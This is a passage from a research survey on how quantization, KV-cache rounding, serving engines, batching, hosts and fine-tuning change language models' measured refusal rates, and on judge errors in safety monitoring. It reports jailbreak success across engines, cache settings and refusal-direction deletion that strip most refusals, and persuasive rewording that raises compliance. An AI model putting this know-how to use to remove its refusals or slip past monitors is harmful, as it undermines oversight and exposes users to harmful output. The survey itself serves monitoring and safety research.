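For Qwen2.5, the judge labeled 21% of replies harmful, while human annotators labeled 38% harmful. About 90% of the judge's harmful labels were correct, so it caught roughly half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. At those rates, a true shift of 19.4 points would appear as about 9 points, not far from the 6.2 measured with the judge.

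The human figure is good evidence for the direction of the shift but only a rough estimate of its size. Kaya read all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's labels differed, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found no harm. Each of those 25 pairs stands for about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The 101 pairs contribute only 4.4 of the 19.4 points, so most of the rest comes from a few of the 25 sampled pairs.

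The human and judge labels differed on 27.9% of the replies that the 128-token limit cut off and on 12.9% of those that ended earlier. Qwen2.5's 4-bit build reached the limit in 85% of its replies. When Kaya raised the limit to 384 tokens on 150 prompts, Qwen2.5's shift rose from +4.0 to +6.0 points and Llama's shift on jailbreaks stayed at −10.7. The limit therefore doesn't seem to have produced either shift.

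A judge can create a shift in the measured compliance rate if its errors depend on the style of the reply and the two builds write differently. Suppose two builds each comply with 30% of harmful requests, but one adds a warning before it helps. A judge that catches 90% of plain compliance and 70% of compliance with a warning (the figures are invented) would report 27% for the build without warnings and 21% for the build with them, a 6-point difference caused only by the warnings. A limit on reply length can have the same effect if one build writes longer preambles.

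Compression does change style. Kadadekar's builds that refused less often also tended to drop their stock opening phrase, and the two judges in that study disagreed mostly about harmful answers with disclaimers. In 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5 carried on past the end of its answer and made up the user's next message. No other tested build did this. To detect whether such style changes bias a judge, a tester needs to get human labels for both builds and calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

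The judge may be a compressed model too. Kaya's judge was a 4-bit build from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B. When Shewale and colleagues rounded a 7-billion-weight Qwen judge to 4 bits, 6.4% of its verdicts changed, 94 for the worse and 96 for the better. Rounding to 4 bits also made that judge easier to fool with wrong answers written to be persuasive, but it made a Mistral judge harder to fool. Anyone monitoring a model should therefore not assume that a new build of the judge will give the same verdicts as the old one.

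## How much do serving software, batching and host change refusal?

Two people can run the same weight file with greedy decoding and still get different replies. Serving software affects the order of the arithmetic, the exact text that reaches the model, and any decoding settings the user leaves unset. Changing the order of the arithmetic rarely turns a refusal into compliance. Other serving choices matter more. For example, rounding the attention cache to very few bits can remove most of a model's refusals.

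### Why the order of additions matters

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, is so coarse that the next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example:

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
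- Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Each output of a network layer is a sum of thousands of products. A graphics processor (GPU) can split this sum into pieces, compute them in parallel and add up the results. The routine that does this, called a *kernel*, may split the sum differently depending on the batch size. For one request it might split each sum into many pieces to use the whole chip, while for 32 requests it might compute each sum in one piece. This changes the order of the additions, so a user's reply can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the time.

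This helps explain why commercial services give varying answers even at temperature 0, as the AI company Thinking Machines observes in its 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company argues that the main cause is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025), rather than parallel parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. Someone monitoring a host who tests it once at a quiet hour and once at a busy one may therefore have changed the configuration by accident.

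The rounding differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a 49.8% chance and "have" 43.9% on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead and the replies diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On a set of contest math problems, its standard deviation across the twelve set-ups was 9 points, compared with less than 2 points for the two ordinary chat models. On a larger set of math problems, the reasoning model's standard deviation was only 1 point. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits removed nearly all the variation.

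These were math scores, and the effect on refusal may differ. A chat model often starts to refuse in its first few words, before rounding differences have built up much. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it refuses or complies, so its refusals could be less stable.

### Batching and refusal

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested refusal directly in four studies, all with greedy decoding. The first sent safety prompts and ability questions to three models with one to three billion weights, in batches of 1 to 32. Batching changed 0.51% of an automatic scorer's labels on the safety prompts but only 0.14% of its labels on the ability questions, so it appeared to affect refusal in particular.

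One reviewer then read 63 of the apparent flips and found that only 17 were real changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer counted as a different decision. This lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16% of labels. That is close to the uncorrected rate for ability questions, so much of the apparent bias against safety may have come from the scorer. The correction is rough because nobody repeated the review. It also covers only flips that the scorer flagged, and any missed flips would raise the rate.

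The second study extended the test to 15 models and found no general bias against safety. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as ability labels. Of the flips between refusing and complying, 159 went toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. The flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict it. The rate of safety flips did correlate, at 0.91, with how often batching changed the wording of a model's replies at all. Kadadekar scored these replies with automatic pattern matching, without the manual correction. If the scoring was as error-prone as in the first study, the true rates are several times lower.

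A server may also batch one user's request with other people's harmful ones. Kadadekar's third study varied the contents of the batch and found no overall effect on refusal, but it could only have detected a change of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 flips between refusing and complying, 28 went toward compliance. That split would be very unlikely if flips were equally likely in both directions, but there were too few flips to change the average much. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had shared a batch, so the study may understate any effect.

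To test the cause, the fourth study used vLLM to rerun 55 prompts that had seemed to flip in the first study. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped. With *batch-invariant* kernels, which keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, no labels flipped and every reply kept its exact wording. This is strong evidence that the order of arithmetic caused those flips, at least in one version of vLLM on one type of GPU. Because Kadadekar chose prompts that had already seemed to flip, 22 out of 55 isn't an estimate of how often flips happen.

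Effects of this size are negligible for population-level monitoring of refusal rates. Even if all 16 flips in 10,000 went the same way, the rate would move by less than a fifth of a percentage point. These flips matter more to someone trying to reproduce a particular refusal.

### Restarts, engines and kernels

A restart or a different engine can change the arithmetic too. Blagojevich and Sunderland compared these changes with quantization on the same 2,400 questions, using two models that choose an answer from a fixed list. The table gives the percentage of choices that changed.

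| What changed | 9-billion-weight model | 27-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 0.17 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 build | 0.21 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 build | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Engine, Transformers to llama.cpp | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Engine, Transformers to vLLM | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 0.42 | 0.58 |
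| 8-bit build, Q8_0 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| 8-bit build, FP8 | 2.12 | 1.62 |
| 4-bit build, Q4_K_M | 5.79 | 3.50 |
| 4-bit build, NVFP4 | 5.79 | 5.67 |

Changing the serving setup altered at most 0.92% of choices, while 4-bit rounding altered 3.5% to 5.8%. The gap is smaller for 8-bit rounding. The larger model's 8-bit Q8_0 build changed 25 choices, and restarting its NVFP4 build changed 22. Someone who compared an 8-bit build with the original model running in a different engine could easily mistake a software effect for a rounding effect.

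The kernel can change without anyone noticing. Transformers has three ways to compute one type of layer in these models, and it picks one based on which packages are installed. The version that Blagojevich and Sunderland used did not report which one it picked. An unrelated software update could therefore change the kernel, which would change about one choice in 200.

A single restart is a poor measure of this background noise. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger model's NVFP4 build three times, the pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 choices. Restarting changed which near-ties flipped but barely changed the size of the quantization effect, since the three runs differed from the 16-bit original on 137, 139 and 137 choices.

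A tester also cannot subtract the engine's effect from a comparison that changes both engine and precision. The smaller model's FP8 build in vLLM differed on 51 choices from the original in vLLM, but on only 47 from the original in Transformers. Changing the engine as well as the precision produced fewer differences because some of the changes cancelled out.

The 2,400 questions covered tasks such as sorting customer requests and answering general-knowledge questions, and none tested refusal. Each answer was a single step, so the same rounding differences might change more labels when the answers are whole replies. The measurements also come from one machine and two models of the same family.

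Heavier use can produce larger effects. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite tests by Li and others in which raising the number of simultaneous users from one to 64 changed up to 3.2% of answers in vLLM. They also cite an experiment by Patodiya on *prefix caching*, which reuses saved calculations when a new prompt starts the same way as an earlier one. Repeated runs of an AI agent diverged in 37% of episodes at 16 bits and in 83% with a 4-bit Q4_K_M build. Without prefix caching, every run repeated exactly. Quantization can therefore make a model more sensitive to its serving software, and a monitor that measures this noise only on the original model may underestimate it for a 4-bit copy.

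### Engines and jailbreaks

The clearest evidence that an engine can affect safety comes from *The Silent Hyperparameter* by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026). They ran models at 16 bits in Transformers and five other engines, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. They used greedy decoding, processed one request at a time, and applied the chat template themselves so that prompt formatting would not differ between engines.

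On the JailbreakBench jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points across the engines, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted the attacks consistently. In vLLM, the attacks succeeded about 52% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 2% against Llama. This contrast fits the margin model from the previous section, since many prompts are probably near the boundary for a model that complies with half of them.

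The 8.9-point gap may overstate how much engines differ in general. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful behaviors, so with one prompt for each, the gap would be about nine prompts. It is also the difference between the highest and lowest of six scores, which would be several points even if the engines only flipped borderline answers at random. Repeating the test with new prompts would show whether the same engines still score highest and lowest.

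Even so, a gap of this size would matter to a monitor if many copies of such a model switched from the engine with the lowest attack success to the one with the highest. The same switch would hardly change the average for a model like Llama.

Readers often can't tell whether the serving setup affected a published refusal rate. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 recent papers in which researchers ran language models on their own hardware. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36% named the inference engine.

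### Hidden defaults and chat templates

Pape and colleagues traced some of the largest score gaps to settings that the engines applied by default. Ollama added a second start-of-text marker to prompts that already had one. Removing the duplicate raised Llama's score on a set of school math problems by 8.3 points. Ollama also applied a *repetition penalty* of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse earlier words. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's math score by 11.7 points.

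The remaining numerical differences between engines had no consistent direction. For example, turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score on 198 science questions by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. An incorrect default is a bigger problem for a monitor than numerical noise, because it affects every user of the engine in the same way and doesn't average out. Pape and colleagues looked for causes only on math and science questions, so it is unknown whether the extra marker, the penalty or something else produced the jailbreak gap.

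Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, compared five ways of running three small models on tests of factual knowledge and social bias. If the user doesn't choose the settings, each program fills in its own. For Llama-3.2-1B, they were:

| Program | Temperature | Top-p | Repetition penalty | Longest reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
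| Transformers | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 20 |
| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.1 | no limit |

The length limits alone could invalidate a refusal test. If a reply is cut off after 16 tokens, a judge sees little more than its opening and could mistake a model that gives a warning before helping for one that refuses.

Masoudian and colleagues estimate that about 39% of the variability between programs comes from the programs themselves rather than from sampling or default settings. For each model and test, they calculated the variance of the scores across the five programs, then averaged these variances. With greedy decoding and matched settings, the average was 0.00074. With every program's own defaults, it was 0.00190:

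share due to the program = 0.00074 ÷ 0.00190 ≈ 39%

The 39% attributed to software is a share of the differences between programs running the same model, not of the differences between models. The estimate also relies on the assumption that the effects of software, sampling and settings add up, which Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. None of the tests measured refusal.

The differences varied by model. With greedy decoding, Gemma-3-1B's scores in the other programs differed from those in Transformers by 1 point or less on average. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average difference was 5.5 points in Ollama and 4.9 in LangChain, a tool for building applications around language models. LangChain used the same weights and engine as Transformers, so Masoudian and colleagues attribute the difference to how LangChain prepared the prompt.

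A chat template can affect refusal for a similar reason. Without the markers from its training, a model may treat a harmful request as text to continue. Patodiya restored coding scores by adding the correct template, which shows how much a missing template can damage a model's abilities. But none of these studies ran the same harmful requests with a correct and a faulty template, so the size of the effect on refusal is unknown. A monitor can at least save the exact string that reaches the model, including the markers, and check that it stays the same between tests.

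### Rounding the attention cache

A serving engine can quantize the KV cache while leaving the weights at 16 bits. The person running the server chooses the cache format, so neither the model's name nor its weight file shows whether the cache was quantized.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, using greedy decoding and a model judge. Their main measure is the share of the original refusals that turn into compliance. The table shows this share for six of the models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

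| Model | 8-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

All six models kept nearly all their refusals with an 8-bit cache and lost most of them with a 2-bit cache. The bit width at which refusals collapsed varied so much between models that a monitor can't apply one correction for a 4-bit cache to all of them.

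The largest losses come from models that had stopped working. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so it could no longer write sensible text. The judge labeled its AdvBench replies mostly as compliance but 97% of its replies to harmless XSTest questions as refusals, up from 5%, so these labels are weak evidence about safety. Gemma-2-9B's loss at 2 bits also came with a rise in perplexity, from 7.7 to about 2,600.

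Mistral-7B's loss of 15.2% at 4 bits can't be explained this way, because its perplexity barely changed. However, the measure counts only changes in one direction. Working back from the published percentages gives the number of prompts that moved each way:

| Model and cache | Prompts | Refused before | Refused after | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | AdvBench (520) | 328 | 322 | 50 | 44 |
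| Mixtral-8x7B, 3-bit | AdvBench (520) | 378 | 403 | 43 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | HarmBench (320) | 209 | 245 | 25 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | AdvBench (520) | 515 | 52 | 465 | 2 |

Mistral lost 50 refusals but gained 44, so its refusal rate fell by only about 1 point. Churn was 18%, about the same as for Kaya's 4-bit Llama with a forced start, whose rate of harmful replies didn't change. The loss therefore looks more like borderline prompts flipping both ways than a general weakening of refusal.

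With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 65.3% to 76.6%, even though the model complied with 12% of the requests it had refused before. It also refused 30% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 8%, and its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31. The model had become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, so tracking only its refusal rate or only its lost refusals would lead to opposite, misleading conclusions about whether it had become safer.

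Mixtral's refusal rate also rose, from 72.7% to 77.5%, but it refused hardly any more harmless questions. The gain could therefore be a real improvement on AdvBench. But the same 3-bit cache lowered Mixtral's refusal rate on HarmBench by 1.6 points, so the gain depends on the prompts.

People already use some 8-bit cache formats. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested two floating-point ones by serving Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM and sending it 100 AdvBench requests. The model refused 99% of requests with a 16-bit cache, 93% with the usual FP8 format and 69% with an FP8 variant that has one fewer mantissa bit. Simulated 8-bit integer rounding had barely reduced this model's refusals, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how a cache format affects refusal. Qwen2.5-7B was the most fragile of the eleven models, so the drop to 69% shows how much one server setting can matter in a bad case, not a typical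 one.

The details of the rounding can matter as much as the format. Keeping the cache for Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits cut its lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9% and used only 7% more memory. Two hosts could therefore both report using a 4-bit cache but serve copies of the same model that refuse at very different rates.

### The same model from different hosts

Many people use open models through a company that hosts them. The host chooses the build, engine, cache format and template, and may change any of them without notice. It may also add a *safety wrapper*, such as a filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model.

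The Chinese lab Moonshot found that its Kimi models gave different benchmark results on third-party hosts than on its own service. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes user reports of strange benchmark scores for its open model K2 Thinking. Wrong decoding settings caused many of these cases, so Moonshot made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. It then found a stark gap between its service and a third-party host on another benchmark, and similar differences were widespread among the hosts it tested. Moonshot has an interest in directing customers to its own service, and it doesn't report how large the gaps were.

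Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six tests for hosts. One checks that the host enforces the decoding settings. The others cover reading text in images, answering questions about images, solving math problems, calling software tools and writing code. The math test requires long answers, which can expose cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. Running all six took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

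None of the six tests measures refusal or any other safety behavior. A host that fails has a fault that might also affect refusal, but passing is weak evidence that refusal is unchanged, since Kadadekar's "hidden danger" builds kept their quality while refusing much less. Adding a few hundred harmful requests, and harmless ones that look dangerous, to the tests would take little compute compared with the long math answers.

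In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open models using data from the last quarter of 2025. Their source, the AI Ping service, listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices for the same model tended to stay close to the developer's own, while speed, maximum prompt length and error handling varied more. Li and colleagues mention safety wrappers and quantization as ways hosts can differ, but measured neither. They also did not test refusal or compare reply quality, so the study can't show whether the 23 hosts of DeepSeek-V3/R1 refuse at the same rate.

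The mix of hosts serving a model might change because some customers use a *router*, a service that sends each request to whichever host suits it best. Li and colleagues estimate that routing would have cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 38% compared with buying it directly from its developer. If a host lowers its price, a router may send it much of a model's traffic within days. Any difference in refusal between the old and new hosts would then change the average refusal rate across users, although no user had chosen a different model. Measuring that difference would require sending the same harmful requests to several hosts at the same time, with fixed decoding settings and repeated runs.

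## How large are configuration effects beside those of fine-tuning?

A shift of a few points from a new build or host matters to a population monitor only if the changes it is looking for are about as small. Many of those changes come from fine-tuning. Their effect on the average depends on how many copies change as well as on how much each one does:

change in average = share of copies that change × shift in each of them

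If 2% of a model's copies go from refusing 90% of harmful requests to refusing none, the average refusal rate falls by 1.8 percentage points (the figures are invented). It falls by the same amount if 60% of copies move to a build that refuses 3 percentage points less often. Anyone monitoring the average therefore needs to know how large each kind of shift usually is in a single copy.

### The same fine-tuning, repeated

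In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions, Dolly and Alpaca. Each set had 14,624 instructions with answers and excluded anything related to safety. They trained each model on each set five times, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They then tested every copy on SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

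Fine-tuning substantially raised the harmful-compliance rate in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The largest gap between seeds was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, where one seed gave a rate of 73% and another gave 82%. Some of this gap is sampling noise, since the responses were sampled at temperature 0.7. Even so, two models fine-tuned with the same recipe and data can differ more than many original models differ from their 4-bit versions.

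Variation between seeds also weakens this study's finding that a higher temperature makes Llama copies more harmful. The ranges across seeds at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed could have concluded the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues loaded the models at 4 bits for training, so rounding might have caused part of the rise in harmful compliance. To separate the content of the training data from the mechanics of training, they had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Harmful compliance rose far less than it had with the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it fell after the first pass and ended slightly above where it started. The content of the original answers therefore caused most of the rise. The test doesn't measure the effect of rounding, because every run used 4-bit loading.

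### From no loss to most of a model's refusals

The effect of harmless fine-tuning on refusal varies widely with the model and the data. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, trained four chat models with 3 to 8 billion weights on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. The average fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, with a median loss of about 25 points. Math data lowered it by 0 to 5.6 points, and Dolly's general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Code data lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B.

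Seth and colleagues trained each combination with one seed. If the seed affects results as much here as in the Canadian study, chance could explain the small losses from math data but not the losses from Dolly.

Other studies found a similar mixture. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that training on 5,000 messages from a booking helpdesk cut clear refusals on SORRY-Bench from 42.6% to single digits, and that the damage was worst when the messages included personal data. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), one family of medical models was consistently safer than its base models, and three others were less safe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that testing a base model doesn't predict how models fine-tuned from it behave.

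### Public descendants of Llama and Qwen

Those experiments mostly used models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published. They began with a census of small models on Hugging Face, where four popular bases had about 2,700 tagged descendants, and chose well-documented models by hand. The main sample has eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B. The sample isn't random, so its averages don't describe all public fine-tunes.

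Han and Takahashi's safety score is 100 minus the average attack success rate on five sets of harmful prompts. Seven of the models had an ordinary purpose, such as coding, calling software tools or following instructions. Four of these scored 1 to 6 points lower than their base, and a Qwen coding model scored 13 points lower. The other two scored higher, one by 6 points and one by 18. The median change was a loss of 2 points. They report an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that includes the version of Llama from before its chat training. Without that version, the average loss is 3.1 points.

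The sample also includes an "abliterated" Llama, a copy with its refusal direction deleted. It should have scored far lower than its base, but it lost only 1.9 points. The deletion may have failed, or the test may have measured refusal badly. The results on harmless prompts make the second explanation quite likely. A model that can't refuse should refuse almost none of these prompts, but by the published scores the abliterated copy refused about 75%, slightly more than its base did.

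Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and any two of them agreed on only 36% to 54% of labels. Han and Takahashi give examples of doubtful labels, including a reply that opened by declining but counted as a successful attack, and an answer about Pikachu's first appearance that counted as a refusal. Such errors may also have reduced the measured changes in the ordinary fine-tunes.

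Other experiments that deliberately removed refusal had much larger effects. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment by Lermen and Rogers-Smith in which training on harmful examples cut refusal in Llama 2 Chat and Mixtral from 100% to about 1%. In the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues, deleting the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its share of safe replies by 30 percentage points.

### A reasoning switch at fixed weights

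Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning and configuration on the same prompts in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They used two safety tests, SORRY-Bench and 1,200 requests from AILuminate. One of their models, Qwen3, has a *thinking mode* that lets the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers by between 1.7 and 9.1 points across all four sizes of Qwen3, though the rise for the largest model was not quite statistically significant. The rises were much larger, at 14 to 22 points, when SORRY-Bench's own judge scored the SORRY-Bench replies. The two smaller models ran at 16 bits and the two larger ones as 4-bit AWQ builds with an 8-bit attention cache. The on–off comparison at each size is fair, but the differences between sizes may partly reflect the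 format.

Reasoning training had a smaller effect, according to the same judge. VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-3B, fulfilled 38.5% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 28.2% for its parent. On AILuminate, the direction of the change depends on how the tester handles unfinished replies. VibeThinker gave no final answer to 36% of those prompts. Of its final answers, 18.3% were unsafe, compared with 15.5% for the parent. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower VibeThinker's figure to 11.7%, below the parent's.

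Sampling temperature mattered less over the usual range. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an openly documented chat model, the share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, the share rose from 3.9% to 8.3% under the main judge but fell from 14.7% to 5.7% under SORRY-Bench's judge, on the same replies. At 1.6, it was zero under SORRY-Bench's judge because the model was writing nonsense.

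Repeating a test with greedy decoding also changed some results. Two runs of OLMo gave unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9%, and only 63% of the SORRY-Bench replies matched exactly. The effect was larger for VibeThinker, whose replies contain long reasoning. Latif and colleagues twice compared it with a version they had trained further for safety, using 200 prompts and the same recorded settings. The further-trained version was 3.0 points less safe in one run and 5.5 points safer in the other. They relied on eight sampled replies per prompt instead of the greedy results.

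Rewording the requests had a larger effect than any of these settings. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original SORRY-Bench requests, but 91.5% when they were rewritten in the persuasive style it complied with most often. When the requests were encoded in four ciphers, it fulfilled only 1.4% on average, probably because it couldn't read or write the ciphers. Revising a monitor's prompts can therefore cause a bigger jump in the measured rate than nearly any change to the models.

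### The effects side by side

In the table, a plus sign means less refusal or more harmful compliance, in percentage points. The fourth column marks results from SORRY-Bench, which several studies use. "Prompts and judge" means the researchers used the benchmark's own judge as well as its prompts.

| What changed | Typical change | Extreme change | Shared test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training or editing** | | | | |
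| Training on harmful examples | +99 | – | no | Fraser and colleagues, citing Lermen and Rogers-Smith |
| Deleting the refusal direction, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | – | no | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Public "abliterated" Llama-3.2-1B | +2 | – | no | Han and Takahashi |
| Harmless fine-tuning, 16 experiments | +25 | +64.5 | no | Seth and colleagues |
| Public task fine-tunes, seven models | +2 | −18 and +13 | no | Han and Takahashi |
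| Fine-tuning on booking messages | over +32 | – | prompts | *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* |
| Reasoning training, Qwen2.5-3B | +10 | – | prompts and judge | Latif and colleagues |
| New random seed, same data | – | 9 apart | prompts and judge | Fraser and colleagues |
| **Configuration** | | | | |
| Thinking mode on, Qwen3 | +22 | – | prompts and judge | Latif and colleagues |
| Temperature raised from 0 to at most 1, OLMo | −2.5 to +1 | – | prompts and judge | Latif and colleagues |
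| Same greedy test run twice, OLMo | 0.5 apart | – | prompts and judge | Latif and colleagues |
| 4-bit builds, three small models | −5 to +4 | – | prompts | Kaya; *Jagged Robustness* |
| 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds | −1 to +5 | +68 | no | Al Hakim and colleagues; Kadadekar |
| 2-bit GGUF builds | – | 16 | no | Kadadekar |
| Deleting whole layers | +15 to +68 | – | no | Dhoka and colleagues |
| 4-bit attention cache | under +4 | +89 | no | *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* |
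| Serving engine | – | 9 apart | no | Pape and colleagues |
| Batch size | under 0.2 | – | no | Kadadekar |

Deliberately removing refusal has a clearly larger effect than most configuration changes, except in extreme cases. Of these, an ordinary quality test would detect the models with deleted layers and the one that lost 89 points with a 4-bit cache, but not the AWQ and GPTQ builds that lost more than 50 points. If refusal collapses in a copy of a small Llama, a monitor should therefore test the 16-bit original in the same software before concluding that someone removed refusal on purpose.

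The smaller effects of fine-tuning on harmless data overlap in size with those of configuration. A loss of 2 points, the median for the public task models, is well within the range for 4-bit builds. It is also hard to measure, since safe-reply rates in the English tests by Al Hakim and colleagues had standard deviations of up to 3.5 points. Fine-tuning on broad instruction data is easier to detect, because its losses of 26 to 44 points exceed the typical effect of any setting in the table that leaves the model working.

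The fairest comparison is between rows with the same prompts and judge. In those rows, switching on thinking mode in Qwen3 had about twice the effect of turning Qwen2.5-3B into a reasoning model, though the ratio is rough because the models differ. But if many users of a model like Qwen3 switched on thinking mode, a monitor could easily mistake the result for the spread of less safe descendants.

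### Comparisons that do not hold

Most of the other rows allow only a rough comparison of effect sizes. One model's refusal rate can differ more between two benchmarks than two models' rates differ on the same benchmark. After medical fine-tuning, the Llama-3.1-8B model that Seth and colleagues tested refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. A monitor that used HarmBench for the original model and AdvBench for the fine-tuned copy could report a large drop in refusals caused mostly by the change of benchmark.

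The starting rate also limits how far a model's refusal rate can fall. A model that refuses every request can lose 99 points, while one that refuses half can lose at most 50. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports only a relative change, a four-fold rise in harmful compliance in some settings. That would be 6 points from a starting rate of 2% and 60 points from 20%, so the result can't go in the table without the starting rates.

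The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of prompts. *Conclusive Report 134-137*, a technical report from the project behind Kadadekar's work, compared automatic safety classifiers with language-model judges. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.147 overall and 0.013 on AdvBench. According to the report, the uncertainty from this disagreement may be as large as the moderate configuration effects being measured.

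General benchmarks can also miss damage that matters in a particular use. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, the share of replies that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 24 prompts, which would mean a rise from 16 replies to 23. The result is a clear warning about this model, but the test is too small to show how the model's loss of safety compares with that of a 4-bit build.

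## Can a configuration be inherited and selected?

Suppose a 4-bit build of a model complies with more harmful requests than the original, and average compliance rises as the build becomes popular. The rise looks like selection, because people copied one version more than another, but someone monitoring these models might dismiss it as noise from a change in configuration. To decide between these descriptions, they need to know whether a configuration can pass from one copy to the next, and they need to choose what counts as a member of the population.

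Selection requires that members of a population differ in some trait, that their descendants resemble them in it, and that members with some values of the trait leave more descendants than others. The members don't have to copy themselves. People copy the models discussed here, although *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes models that copy themselves. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) notes that George Price, who derived the equation below, held that selection applies even to collections of inanimate objects.

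### Studies of models as an evolving population

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. They linked derived models to their parents and treated the descriptive text that Hugging Face stores about each model as its DNA. Most of the traits they followed are categories in that text, such as a model's license, languages or task. A mutation is a difference between parent and child. For traits with several values, they calculate:

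mutation rate = 1 − (number of values both models list ÷ number of values either lists)

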